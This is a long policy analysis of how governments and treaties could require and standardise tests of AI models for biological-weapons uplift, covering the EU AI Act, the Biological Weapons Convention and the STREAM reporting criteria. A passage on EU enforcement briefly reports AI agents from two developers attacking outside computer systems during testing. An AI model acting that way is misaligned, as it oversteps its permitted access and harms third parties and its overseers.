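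The first obstacle is that biological evaluations are hard to compare between companies, because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. GovAI recommends reporting biological uplift in a standardised format and linking each capability threshold to a named response. Heron's developer would then have to specify, for example, that passing its expert-level tier means restricting access to vetted users, and the AI Office could check whether it had done so. Stelling and colleagues found the companies' frameworks vague, which shows why this is necessary.

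Companies also mainly test the version of a model that they sell to the public. Some run trusted-access programmes, in which vetted users get a version with fewer restrictions. A virologist might reasonably need a version of Heron that doesn't refuse questions about viruses. But those refusals may be the main reason the developer judged the public version safe, so the less restricted version needs a separate assessment of who gets it, what they could do with it and what would happen if someone stole an account. GovAI wants evaluations of trusted-access programmes, as well as reports on how well safeguards resist biological misuse.

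The last obstacle is that the AI Office can see little of how companies monitor, escalate and respond to biological findings before and after release. GovAI proposes procedures for monitoring models in use and reporting incidents, and these might cover the March discovery about Heron.

GovAI has a stake in the subject because it belongs to a consortium that the AI Office pays for technical help on CBRN risks. Its diagnosis nevertheless fits the code, which lets each company choose the comparison group, the pass mark and the format. The recommendations would do more to improve companies' disclosures than to standardize their tests. Companies can't adopt all of them alone, because some require new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

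### Who signed the code

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must comply on transparency and copyright in other ways. Its commitments on biological testing are the same as those of the full signatories. Soares (2026) confirms in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed.

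The Commission's list does not include the big Chinese developers or EvolutionaryScale, which created ESM3. Many of the smaller companies on it probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter currently requires nothing of them.

Meta refused to sign the code but still has to comply with Article 55. It would need to show that its own approach is adequate, and GovAI notes that the Commission draws on the code when judging such alternatives. Officials know what a signatory has promised to send them and when, but they have to work out separately what to expect from Meta. Refusing the code gives a company more freedom over its method but also more legal uncertainty.

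Mistral never published the framework it promised at Seoul. Because it has signed the code, it must now give a framework to the AI Office if it makes a model in this class.

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that helps them apply the code consistently. The taskforce could be the quickest place to agree on a common biological reporting form, since the main developers are already members and the code would not need rewriting. However, Meta and the Chinese developers would have no say in the form.

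### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, while California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market.

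Providers have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission's inspection rules are the strictest in this field. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets it demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer doesn't see the test questions, which is especially useful for sensitive biological tests.

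The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous twelve months. This sensible rule may be awkward to apply, because the few groups able to test for biological misuse often work for the developers too. The company under investigation can object to an expert, and it has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined.

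In urgent cases the Commission can order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health. Since the Commission may not receive a Model Report until launch day, that evidence would probably have to come from another source. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* mentions two new possible sources, a tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints.

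Few staff are available for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit just before the powers began. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports them. The AI Office has also bought in biology expertise. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the Office as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, with GovAI and SaferAI among the other members.

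SecureBio had already won a contract for such evaluations from CAISI, the American institute, so one organisation is now building biological tests for both the EU and the United States. Neither contract requires the two governments to use the same tests, and they may well want different ones. But if their methods converge, the shared contractor could be a bigger reason than any of the declarations.

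The AI Office took the first formal action on 29 August 2026, when it sent two sets of legally binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies can be fined for misleading answers. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers on safety are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

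In October the Commission confirmed that it was examining Anthropic and OpenAI over incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside computer systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that both companies received requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. These subjects match the August requests, so the two reports may describe the same letters. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the rules' first enforcement test. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. This suggests that incident reporting works, at least when a company knows the news will come out anyway.

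The case has exposed a legal dispute that matters for biology. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and the agents were still being tested. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the EU would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. A dangerous result in a biological test has no such effect. If Heron's developer found during training that the model could help make a weapon, and then used it only inside the company, the developer might never have to report this to the AI Office, even though someone might steal the model.

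On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. By then the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation, a decision or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model, and none of its requests had publicly singled out biological risk. It is too early to call this a failure. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would "set the tone for years", and six months will not be up until February 2027. But the agent incidents were public, embarrassing and easy to identify. A weak biological evaluation would be none of these, so the Commission would have to look for it.

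### The European standard that doesn't exist yet

The code is meant to be replaced by something more exact. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the Commission can ask the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard on the duties for general-purpose models. If they refuse, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. Like a harmonised standard, these give a presumption of conformity to companies that follow them. A company that departs from them must show its own solution is at least as good.

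Either document could settle what the code leaves open. It could define "novice", require developers to report results against both novices and experts, specify when testers must provide search tools, and even set a pass mark. Heron's developer could still choose another method but would have to prove that it was equivalent, and most companies would probably find it cheaper to follow the standard.

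There appear to be no harmonised standards or common specifications for general-purpose models yet. The standards bodies have been working on the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and progress has been slow. The European Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and most of those rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

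Article 55, by contrast, has applied since 2025, so developers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them without knowing exactly what a standardised protocol is. That was probably the better choice for biology, because waiting for a standard would have meant no legal duty for several years. But it also means that the first real definition of an adequate test may come from the AI Office's reaction to a particular company's Model Report, which other developers might never see.

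Test questions go out of date quickly, so a standard could set only the definitions, test conditions and reporting form, and leave the question sets to the AI Office and its contractors, who can replace them as models improve.

### Whether the EU can set the standard for everyone

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond Europe. Companies that sell in the EU often find it easier to follow its rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* presents the Act's provisions on general-purpose models as a possible global benchmark. The American research centre CSET similarly thought the code of practice might indicate the practices that shape expectations of frontier AI worldwide.

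The argument is stronger for testing than for most parts of the Act. Heron's abilities are the same in Paris and in Chicago, so its developer has little reason to run separate biological evaluations for the EU and the United States. Once it has hired the experts and built the tests, it can use the results everywhere at almost no extra cost. Most of the leading American developers have signed the code, even though their government opposes global governance of AI.

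A company can, however, keep a model out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access. Anthropic had limited the model to selected partners, and only the British institute had tested it directly. EU law was not the reason for the restriction. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, but they might not have helped, because they depend on a company putting its model on the EU market.

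Companies can also vary what they sell by region. Heron's developer could monitor biological questions carefully for European users and less carefully for everyone else. Even Europeans would then be less protected, because a person planning an attack could use Heron from another country, and a disease can cross borders. Withholding an openly published model from the EU has even less effect, since people there can usually find a copy regardless of the licence.

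Political pressure is a further limit. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission may hesitate to take an American model off the market over a disputed biological test, especially if the test has no agreed pass mark.

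A developer that leaves Europe also loses customers in a large market to its competitors. It seems unlikely that several leading companies would withdraw completely while the code lets each of them choose its own method, because the cost of complying is modest. A stricter standard would make leaving more attractive, although a company that already tests seriously would gain little by it.

So far, companies that want access to the EU market have had a duty to test and document their models, but each uses its own test. Other governments do not automatically benefit from the results, because the Act requires the Commission to keep the information it receives confidential. If the AI Office concluded that Heron's biological evaluation was inadequate, the Japanese or Kenyan institute could learn of it only through a separate arrangement or a public decision.

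## The Biological Weapons Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540

The law against biological weapons binds far more governments than any law on AI. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the weapons. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, counts 189 member states, and they include the United States, China and every EU country. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges all UN members to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Both texts long predate concerns about chatbots, and neither mentions AI or model testing. Whether they oblige a government to have a model like Heron tested depends on how broadly one interprets their general duties.

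### What the convention asks of states

Under Article I, a state promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also gives up weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile ends. The article defines what is forbidden by purpose, not by a list of substances, so it didn't go out of date as biology advanced. The ban applies whatever the method of production, and a government that used an AI model to develop a biological weapon would still break it.

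Article III bars a state from transferring the banned items to "any recipient whatsoever" and from assisting, encouraging or inducing "in any way" another state, a group of states or an international organisation to make or acquire them. Read literally, the ban on assistance does not cover help to private individuals. The members have narrowed that gap at their review conferences by agreeing that Article III also covers recipients below the national level. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) cites the members' call for export controls that allow "direct and indirect transfers relevant to the Convention" only for permitted uses.

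The Biological Weapons Convention covers private conduct mainly through Article IV, which requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The treaty leaves governments to decide which measures are necessary, and they usually criminalize these activities and regulate laboratories and exports.

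Under Article X, by contrast, members promise to share equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses as fully as possible, and to apply the convention in a way that avoids hampering economic or technological development. Many developing countries see this as their main benefit from the treaty. A government that wanted to restrict a model with medical uses could expect others to cite Article X in objection.

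### The missing inspectors

The BWC has no system for checking whether members obey it. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia tried both in 2022, with accusations about laboratories in Ukraine. The other members did not agree on a conclusion, and the Council voted down Russia's proposal for an inquiry.

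Governments once tried to add inspections to the treaty. In 1994 they set up the Ad Hoc Group to strengthen it, and the group went on to negotiate a legally binding protocol. A session report by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1998) lists the United States and Russia among the participants. The draft protocol would have required states to declare certain facilities, allowed visits and investigations, and created an organisation to run the system. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the talks stopped. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

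The American objection had some merit. A vaccine laboratory can have much the same equipment as a weapons laboratory, so an inspector may learn a lot about the business and still be unsure what the work is for. Twenty-one years later, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still asking for a "politically acceptable verification protocol", according to Global Issues' *‘Critical opportunity’ to protect against biological warfare, countries hear* (2022).

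Testing AI models runs into a similar problem, because a thorough tester needs access to a developer's secrets, and a model's helpful answer to a virologist may look the same as one to a terrorist. The failure of 2001 also means that if BWC members agreed tomorrow that every government must have capable models tested, the convention would have no inspectors to check compliance.

### What Resolution 1540 adds

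The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so its requirements bind every UN member. Those members include Israel, which has not signed the BWC, and Egypt and Syria, which have signed but not ratified it.

Under the resolution, states must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to obtain or use these weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using the weapons, or from assisting or financing an attempt. They must also effectively control "related materials" by securing them, policing borders and controlling exports. Like the Seoul ministers' statement, the resolution would cover a terrorist cell that uses Heron but not a government weapons programme, which falls under the BWC.

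Resolution 1540 is most likely to cover AI through its term "related materials." The Council defined the term to include technology that could help someone design or produce a weapon, if a multilateral treaty or arrangement covers the technology or a state has put it on its own control list. A government could therefore bring a model under the resolution by listing it. The United States came close in January 2025, when it added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export controls. But it exempted openly published models, and in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

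In Resolution 2325 of 2016, the Council called on states to take rapid advances in science and technology into account when they carry out Resolution 1540. This supports reading Resolution 1540 to cover newer technologies, though the call is weaker than an obligation. A committee of the Council's members collects national reports and helps governments find gaps in their laws, but it does not carry out inspections and cannot punish states with poor controls.

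### Does releasing an untested model break the law?

Suppose Heron's developer publicly releases the model's weights. Nobody has tested Heron for biological misuse, and the country where the developer is based has no law requiring a test. Months later, a small group uses Heron to help make a biological weapon. A lawyer who wants to hold that country's government responsible would probably start with Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention.

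The government had to take any measures necessary to prevent such weapons. It can hardly say that the danger was unforeseen, because ministers from 27 countries recognised it in writing in Seoul. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study of openly published models, points out that nobody can recall the weights after release and that users can strip out the safeguards cheaply. The last good moment to prevent the harm was therefore before publication, and without a test the government could not know that there was anything to prevent. On this argument, testing was a necessary measure that the government failed to take.

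A 2007 judgment of the International Court of Justice on the duty to prevent genocide supports the argument. In that case, between Bosnia and Serbia, the court held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it, and that the duty begins when the state learns of a serious risk or "should normally have learned" of it. If the same reasoning applied to biological weapons, a government could not excuse itself by saying it had never looked for the risk.

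The BWC's wording makes it hard to apply to Heron. Article I doesn't cover the model itself, because Heron is neither an agent nor a toxin and nobody designed it to deliver one. Article III is also hard to apply, because a private company released Heron, and international law does not normally treat a private company's act as the act of its government. Article IV does cover private conduct, but only in places under the state's jurisdiction or control. If the group downloaded Heron in another country and built its weapon there, the developer's home government could argue that Article IV made the other country responsible for prevention.

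In its 2007 judgment, the court also held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, and it declined to lay down a general rule for other treaties. By analogy, a state would not breach its duty to prevent if nobody exploited a reckless release. A state can breach its duty to legislate even if no attack occurs, but a government that has made biological weapons work a serious crime has a respectable defence. Under Resolution 1540, it could also point out that Heron was not on any control list.

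Lawyers may also interpret a treaty by looking at its members' practice, which so far is evidence against a duty to test models. No government appears to have accused another of violating the BWC by letting a company release a model. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. They write that one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another thinks too dangerous to publish. Several governments promote open publication. If every untested release were a breach, many members would be violating the treaty, but none of them seems to believe it is doing so.

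The broad claim therefore fails, but a narrower one is harder to dismiss. Suppose Institute A, a government body, had tested Heron before release and reported that the model gave novices substantial help towards a weapon. If the government had the power to act but did nothing, and an attack followed on its territory, it would struggle to show that it had taken "any necessary measures". The case against the government would be even stronger if a state laboratory had built and published Heron, because the release would then be the state's own act.

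Under this narrower reading, a government that never sets up a testing institute may be in a safer legal position than one that does, because knowing more about a model makes a government easier to blame. Only the "should have learned" standard removes that advantage, and no court has applied it to the BWC.

Even a complete legal victory would not produce a testing standard, because a court could require governments to evaluate capable models without specifying how. The BWC's members could be more specific, because they can agree at a review conference on how to interpret the treaty. The BWC Working Group's 2025 draft could provide a basis for this. It would have states develop national measures against "the possible intentional misuse of biology arising from emerging and converging technologies", and it applies Article IV's phrase "prohibit and prevent" to those measures. The same sentence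 would have states take national circumstances into account, which would give a reluctant government an easy excuse not to act.

### What states have said about AI

BWC members discuss AI more than their draft texts suggest. The draft measures on science and technology mention "emerging and converging technologies" but do not name AI. These voluntary measures encourage states to watch for risks, share national approaches and look ahead for technologies that someone could misuse. A government could use them to present its work on model evaluation to the other members, but it would not be required to do any such work.

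Opening the Working Group's August 2026 session, its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, cited reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that a gap might open between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, who follows the meetings for a network of non-governmental organisations.

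Meyer returned to the subject in September, at a seminar on how states implement the BWC domestically. He used a recent announcement by Anthropic to show how AI combined with biotechnology could make biological knowledge easier to obtain and apply. He stressed that the technology has good uses, and said the convention had to protect scientific progress without making banned activities easier. This account comes from *Постпред Бразилии предупредил об угрозе создания биологического оружия* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency Prime.

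Prime reported that Anthropic had stopped several attempts "by artificial intelligence" to create a biological weapon. According to Fakti's account of Anthropic's September report, people had tried to use AI for research with possible weapons uses, and Anthropic had blocked them. Fakti's version is more plausible and fits the law better, since Article IV of the Convention and Resolution 1540 require states to stop people from developing such weapons. In the remarks Prime quotes, Meyer did not ask governments to test models before release.

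Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most explicit call for common tests at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. He asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons and for common standards for testing models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The testing standards would be new, but for states the ban would mostly repeat Article I of the Convention, which already covers every method of production. France wanted an international framework to regulate AI, and China asked for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. The United States opposed a global regulator and preferred governments to build their own expertise and share best practices.

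The BWC's records make it hard to tell how many governments have written about AI in any detail. States submitted 44 working papers to their December 2025 meeting, but the official list in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) shows only who submitted each paper, not its subject. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the outside expert Khotcholava (2026) argues that any measures to strengthen the treaty must cover risks that AI makes possible.

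### A civil society proposal for tests before release

Non-governmental experts produced the fullest proposal on testing to come out of the discussions around the BWC, INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (December 2025). INHR is a non-profit with an office in Geneva, and "AIxBio" means the combination of AI and biotechnology. The 20 recommendations grew out of an unofficial dialogue between Chinese, American and other specialists, some of whom met in Geneva during BWC talks. Fourteen organisations endorsed them, including Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and St Petersburg State University.

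INHR wants national rules to include standards for safety evaluations before deployment, with thresholds that depend on what a model can do. It says governments should start with capabilities that could lead to global harm, make these evaluations routine, and consider in advance what should happen when a model has such a capability. INHR suggests that specialised biological models could be assessed before anyone builds them.

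INHR recommends that governments be able to run or oversee their own red-team exercises. It says testers shouldn't confirm a worrying result in a laboratory if that would mean creating something dangerous, and it proposes safe substitute experiments for such cases. It also wants tests to cover models together with the robots and software they work with, and the UN's scientific panel later recommended much the same.

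INHR does not supply a standard. Its glossary defines general-purpose and biological models but not "novice" or "uplift", and its recommendations contain no baseline or pass mark. The recommendations still show that experts from rival countries can agree that models should be tested before release. Endorsement was probably easier because it committed no government to anything. INHR also notes that not every participant in the dialogue shares all of the views.

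INHR addresses nearly all of this to national governments. For the BWC, it recommends only that members consider a mechanism for scientific support on the risks from AI and other new technologies. This division seems realistic, because national regulators can demand a test from Heron's developer, while the BWC has no power over companies and hardly any staff.

### The American proposal to verify compliance with AI

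The United States ended the talks on a verification protocol in 2001. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how the system would work.

Such a system might compare states' declarations about their laboratories with scientific publications, trade records and satellite images, and flag discrepancies for human analysts. This could make off-site checks cheaper, but it would not remove the old difficulty that the BWC's prohibitions depend on purpose. Software may detect that a laboratory has bought unusual equipment, but someone still has to establish why. Under the Working Group's draft, any verification method should provide "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance", and a government would have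 good grounds to object to an accusation from a program whose reasoning nobody could examine.

This proposal uses AI to verify a state's behaviour, whereas a biological capability evaluation tests the AI model itself. The two are easy to confuse because both involve AI and biological weapons. Heron might be excellent at spotting contradictions in national declarations, but Institutes A and B would learn almost nothing from this about how much it helps a novice. An error in verification may lead to a false accusation against a government, while an error in evaluation may put a dangerous model on the market.

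A model that can recognise signs of a weapons programme presumably encodes a fair amount of knowledge about such programmes, so a verification system built on such a model would need a biological capability evaluation before many governments had access to it.

The American legal position has been less ambitious than the speech. When the Working Group discussed verification in August 2026, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events. A voluntary AI system might still teach states something. The draft report encourages voluntary trials of verification measures with industry, and those trials could include an American prototype. But a state with a secret programme would be the least likely to volunteer.

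### The Working Group and its deadline

The convention's members set up the Working Group on the strengthening of the convention at their Ninth Review Conference in 2022. Its mandate covers seven subjects, including scientific developments, compliance and verification, and national implementation, and allows for "possible legally-binding measures". The conference also decided to work towards two new mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to promote international cooperation under Article X. The group had 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and was supposed to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

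The working group's December 2025 session ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025), and the members added another session in February 2026. At their annual meeting that December, the members could not even agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and they adopted the meeting's report on the first of three scheduled days.

The group decides by consensus, so any member can hold up the result. Guthrie reports that the great majority of delegations broadly support the draft, but that Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also raised objections in August 2026. It wanted to delete a reference to Chinese-backed biosecurity guidelines, objected to wording that would let outside donors pay for cooperation projects, and was the only delegation not to accept a compromise on how to choose scientific experts.

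Guthrie thinks the hardest dispute is about trade. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment or technology, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves. This dispute has divided the members for decades and has little to do with AI. Yet it can block everything else, because delegations have agreed to each paragraph only on the assumption that they will later agree on the whole document. The science mechanism might therefore never be created, even if its own text were complete and uncontroversial.

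By the end of the August session, delegations had agreed 93.5% of the draft, formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The remainder includes the questions that the chair had set aside as too divisive, such as the role of consensus in the new bodies, so the percentage overstates how close delegations were to a deal. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

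### The science mechanism and its chemical counterpart

For AI, the most useful part of the draft is the science and technology mechanism. A Review Group would examine developments relevant to the treaty and report to the members every year, with a five-year compilation for each review conference. The mechanism would also have a Reporting Committee, and temporary working groups could study particular subjects. The experts would act in their own capacity rather than represent their governments.

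A temporary group on AI could compare how governments and companies test for biological misuse, and recommend shared definitions of "novice" and "uplift". One advantage over the UN's scientific panel on AI is that the group's advice would go to the officials responsible for biological weapons law, though it would not bind them.

The obvious worry is that the mechanism will move too slowly. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), biosecurity expert Cassidy Nelson notes that developers update AI models within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years. She wants the members to make AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first theme when they create it, rather than spend another year deciding what it should study. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, has already shown that the subject suits the format by running a simulation of a BWC advisory body with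 AI as its topic. However, the participants did not try to write recommendations, the stage at which governments would be most likely to disagree.

The model for the mechanism is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the separate treaty on chemical weapons. Meyer's August 2025 proposal drew on comparable parts of the Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). The Board's 25 independent experts advise the OPCW's director-general. The Board already has a temporary working group on AI, which held its second meeting in Shanghai in June 2025 (OPCW, 2025) and its third that September at the OPCW's chemistry and technology centre.

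The chemical side could start earlier because it could build on the OPCW, which has several hundred staff, including inspectors, and can use scientific advice in its own work. The BWC's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has four full-time staff, one of them in a temporary post. The Working Group's draft would increase the number to seven but also add two new mechanisms to their duties. Seven people could organise meetings on AI evaluations and circulate the results, but they could not run evaluations themselves or check anyone else's.

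The OPCW's advisers on AI can only make recommendations, and neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the BWC requires governments to test language models. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have a procedure for amending its lists of controlled chemicals, so scientific advice could lead to binding rules. The BWC has no such lists, so its members would have to act on any recommendation from its new mechanism at a meeting or review conference.

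### The position in December 2026

The Working Group entered December 2026 without an adopted report. UNODA's meeting page, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, lists the group's tenth session for 7 to 11 December. Those were the last working days under its mandate. The annual Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December.

The Tenth Review Conference, which would decide what to do with the report, is due in 2027 but had no fixed date at the start of December. The 2025 Meeting of States Parties set dates only for the 2026 meetings. CBW Events expected the December 2026 meeting to choose the conference's dates.

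If the Working Group fails, Guthrie doubts that members would pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have begun to consider a different forum, and he suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as the obvious candidate. The Protocol would be a weaker basis for AI testing than the Convention, because it bans only the use of biological weapons, and a model's help comes much earlier, while someone is still trying to make one.

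If the group succeeds, the 2027 conference could create the science mechanism at once. Meyer told delegations in August 2026 that the group might have to find ways for the conference to carry out parts of its decisions immediately. Verification would take longer under the 2025 draft, which assigns it to another working group that would normally report to the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032.

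## Shared methods for testing and reporting

If the members of the Biological Weapons Convention create a science body in 2027, its experts could start from the technical documents on biological evaluation that researchers, AI developers and standards organisations have been drafting for several years. A treaty body, a regulator or the G7 could adopt any of these documents. STREAM, the most developed of them, covers only how developers report one kind of test. GovAI has outlined a way to judge safeguards, and an international working group has published its plans. The formal international standards on testing AI don't cover biology.

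### What a developer discloses under STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 of STREAM in 2025. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, along with sample answers and a three-page template. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives that depend on whether people or software grade the answers and whether there is a human comparison group.

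The developer first describes the threat being tested by naming the kind of attacker, the route to harm, and the model ability that would help. It gives a sample question, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. It then states what score would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether it chose that score before running the test. In one worked example, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, rules out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only minor evidence of that ability and means more testing is needed.

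The next criteria cover the details of the questions and grading, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores with their margins of error, and the human scores. The remaining criteria, on interpretation, cover the developer's overall conclusion, what evidence would prove it wrong, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement among staff about the results. Outsiders rarely learn whether a safety team had two days or a month to read the results.

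To earn full marks, the developer of the imaginary model Heron would also have to report results under alternative test conditions, so it would publish both Heron's 30% score from memory and its 46% score with a search tool. The developer could still choose whether to compare these with novices' scores or experts' scores.

All of this has to appear in one document, so a developer gets no credit for human scores reported only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

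The lead authors each extended an earlier checklist by one of their colleagues, merged the results, and took comments from experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people then used a late draft to grade two real model reports and see whether their grades matched.

Version 1 of STREAM offers only preliminary advice on uplift studies and isn't designed for red-teaming, which leaves a large gap. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks were the only biological tests in use whose published results outsiders could clearly interpret, so STREAM began with the type of test that was already reported best. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rates Anthropic's uplift trials with experts as the most relevant to risk among the indicators it compares, but notes that they are not standardised. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* fills part of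 the gap, but it covers AI in general rather than biology specifically.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) grades the reports that accompanied OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they let the companies dispute the grades before publication. The model reports came out before STREAM, so the grades reflect ordinary practice, not compliance with STREAM. They probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is, because the researchers chose some of the most detailed reports available.

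Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one of the three reports, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met at all. No company printed a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what would prove its conclusions wrong. The reports met fewer criteria for any single test than these combined figures suggest, with Google's meeting at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even counting partial credit, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23.

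The missing details could change what a reader concludes. OpenAI ran an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks a single right answer. Its new model, o3, and the older o1 both scored 59%, suggesting that models had stopped improving at virology. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which a model must find every right answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report, but a sentence about the easier format might have kept readers from concluding that progress had stopped.

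Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They acknowledge that their comparison is flawed because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

Much of this would be easy to fix. A developer could copy the number of questions and the human scores from the original paper in a few minutes, and each company already reports something that the others leave out. Grading is harder to fix. The researchers had detailed rules, and two of them worked independently on most tests, but they still thought some subjective judgement was unavoidable. This is tolerable in a voluntary checklist, but a regulator that wanted to fine companies for poor reports would need tighter wording.

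Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for later models, so it is hard to know whether STREAM has changed what developers disclose about biology. STREAM still seems to be at version 1, although updates were planned. General reporting formats have kept developing. *Evaluation Cards* introduces one with a monitoring tool that covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and finds systematic gaps in what developers report.

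### The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy and reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorts biological evaluations by subject as well as by method. The four subjects are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to carry out project steps without human help. It further divides hazardous knowledge by the stage of an attack, from the first idea to the aftermath. Tests of safeguards can fall under any of the four subjects.

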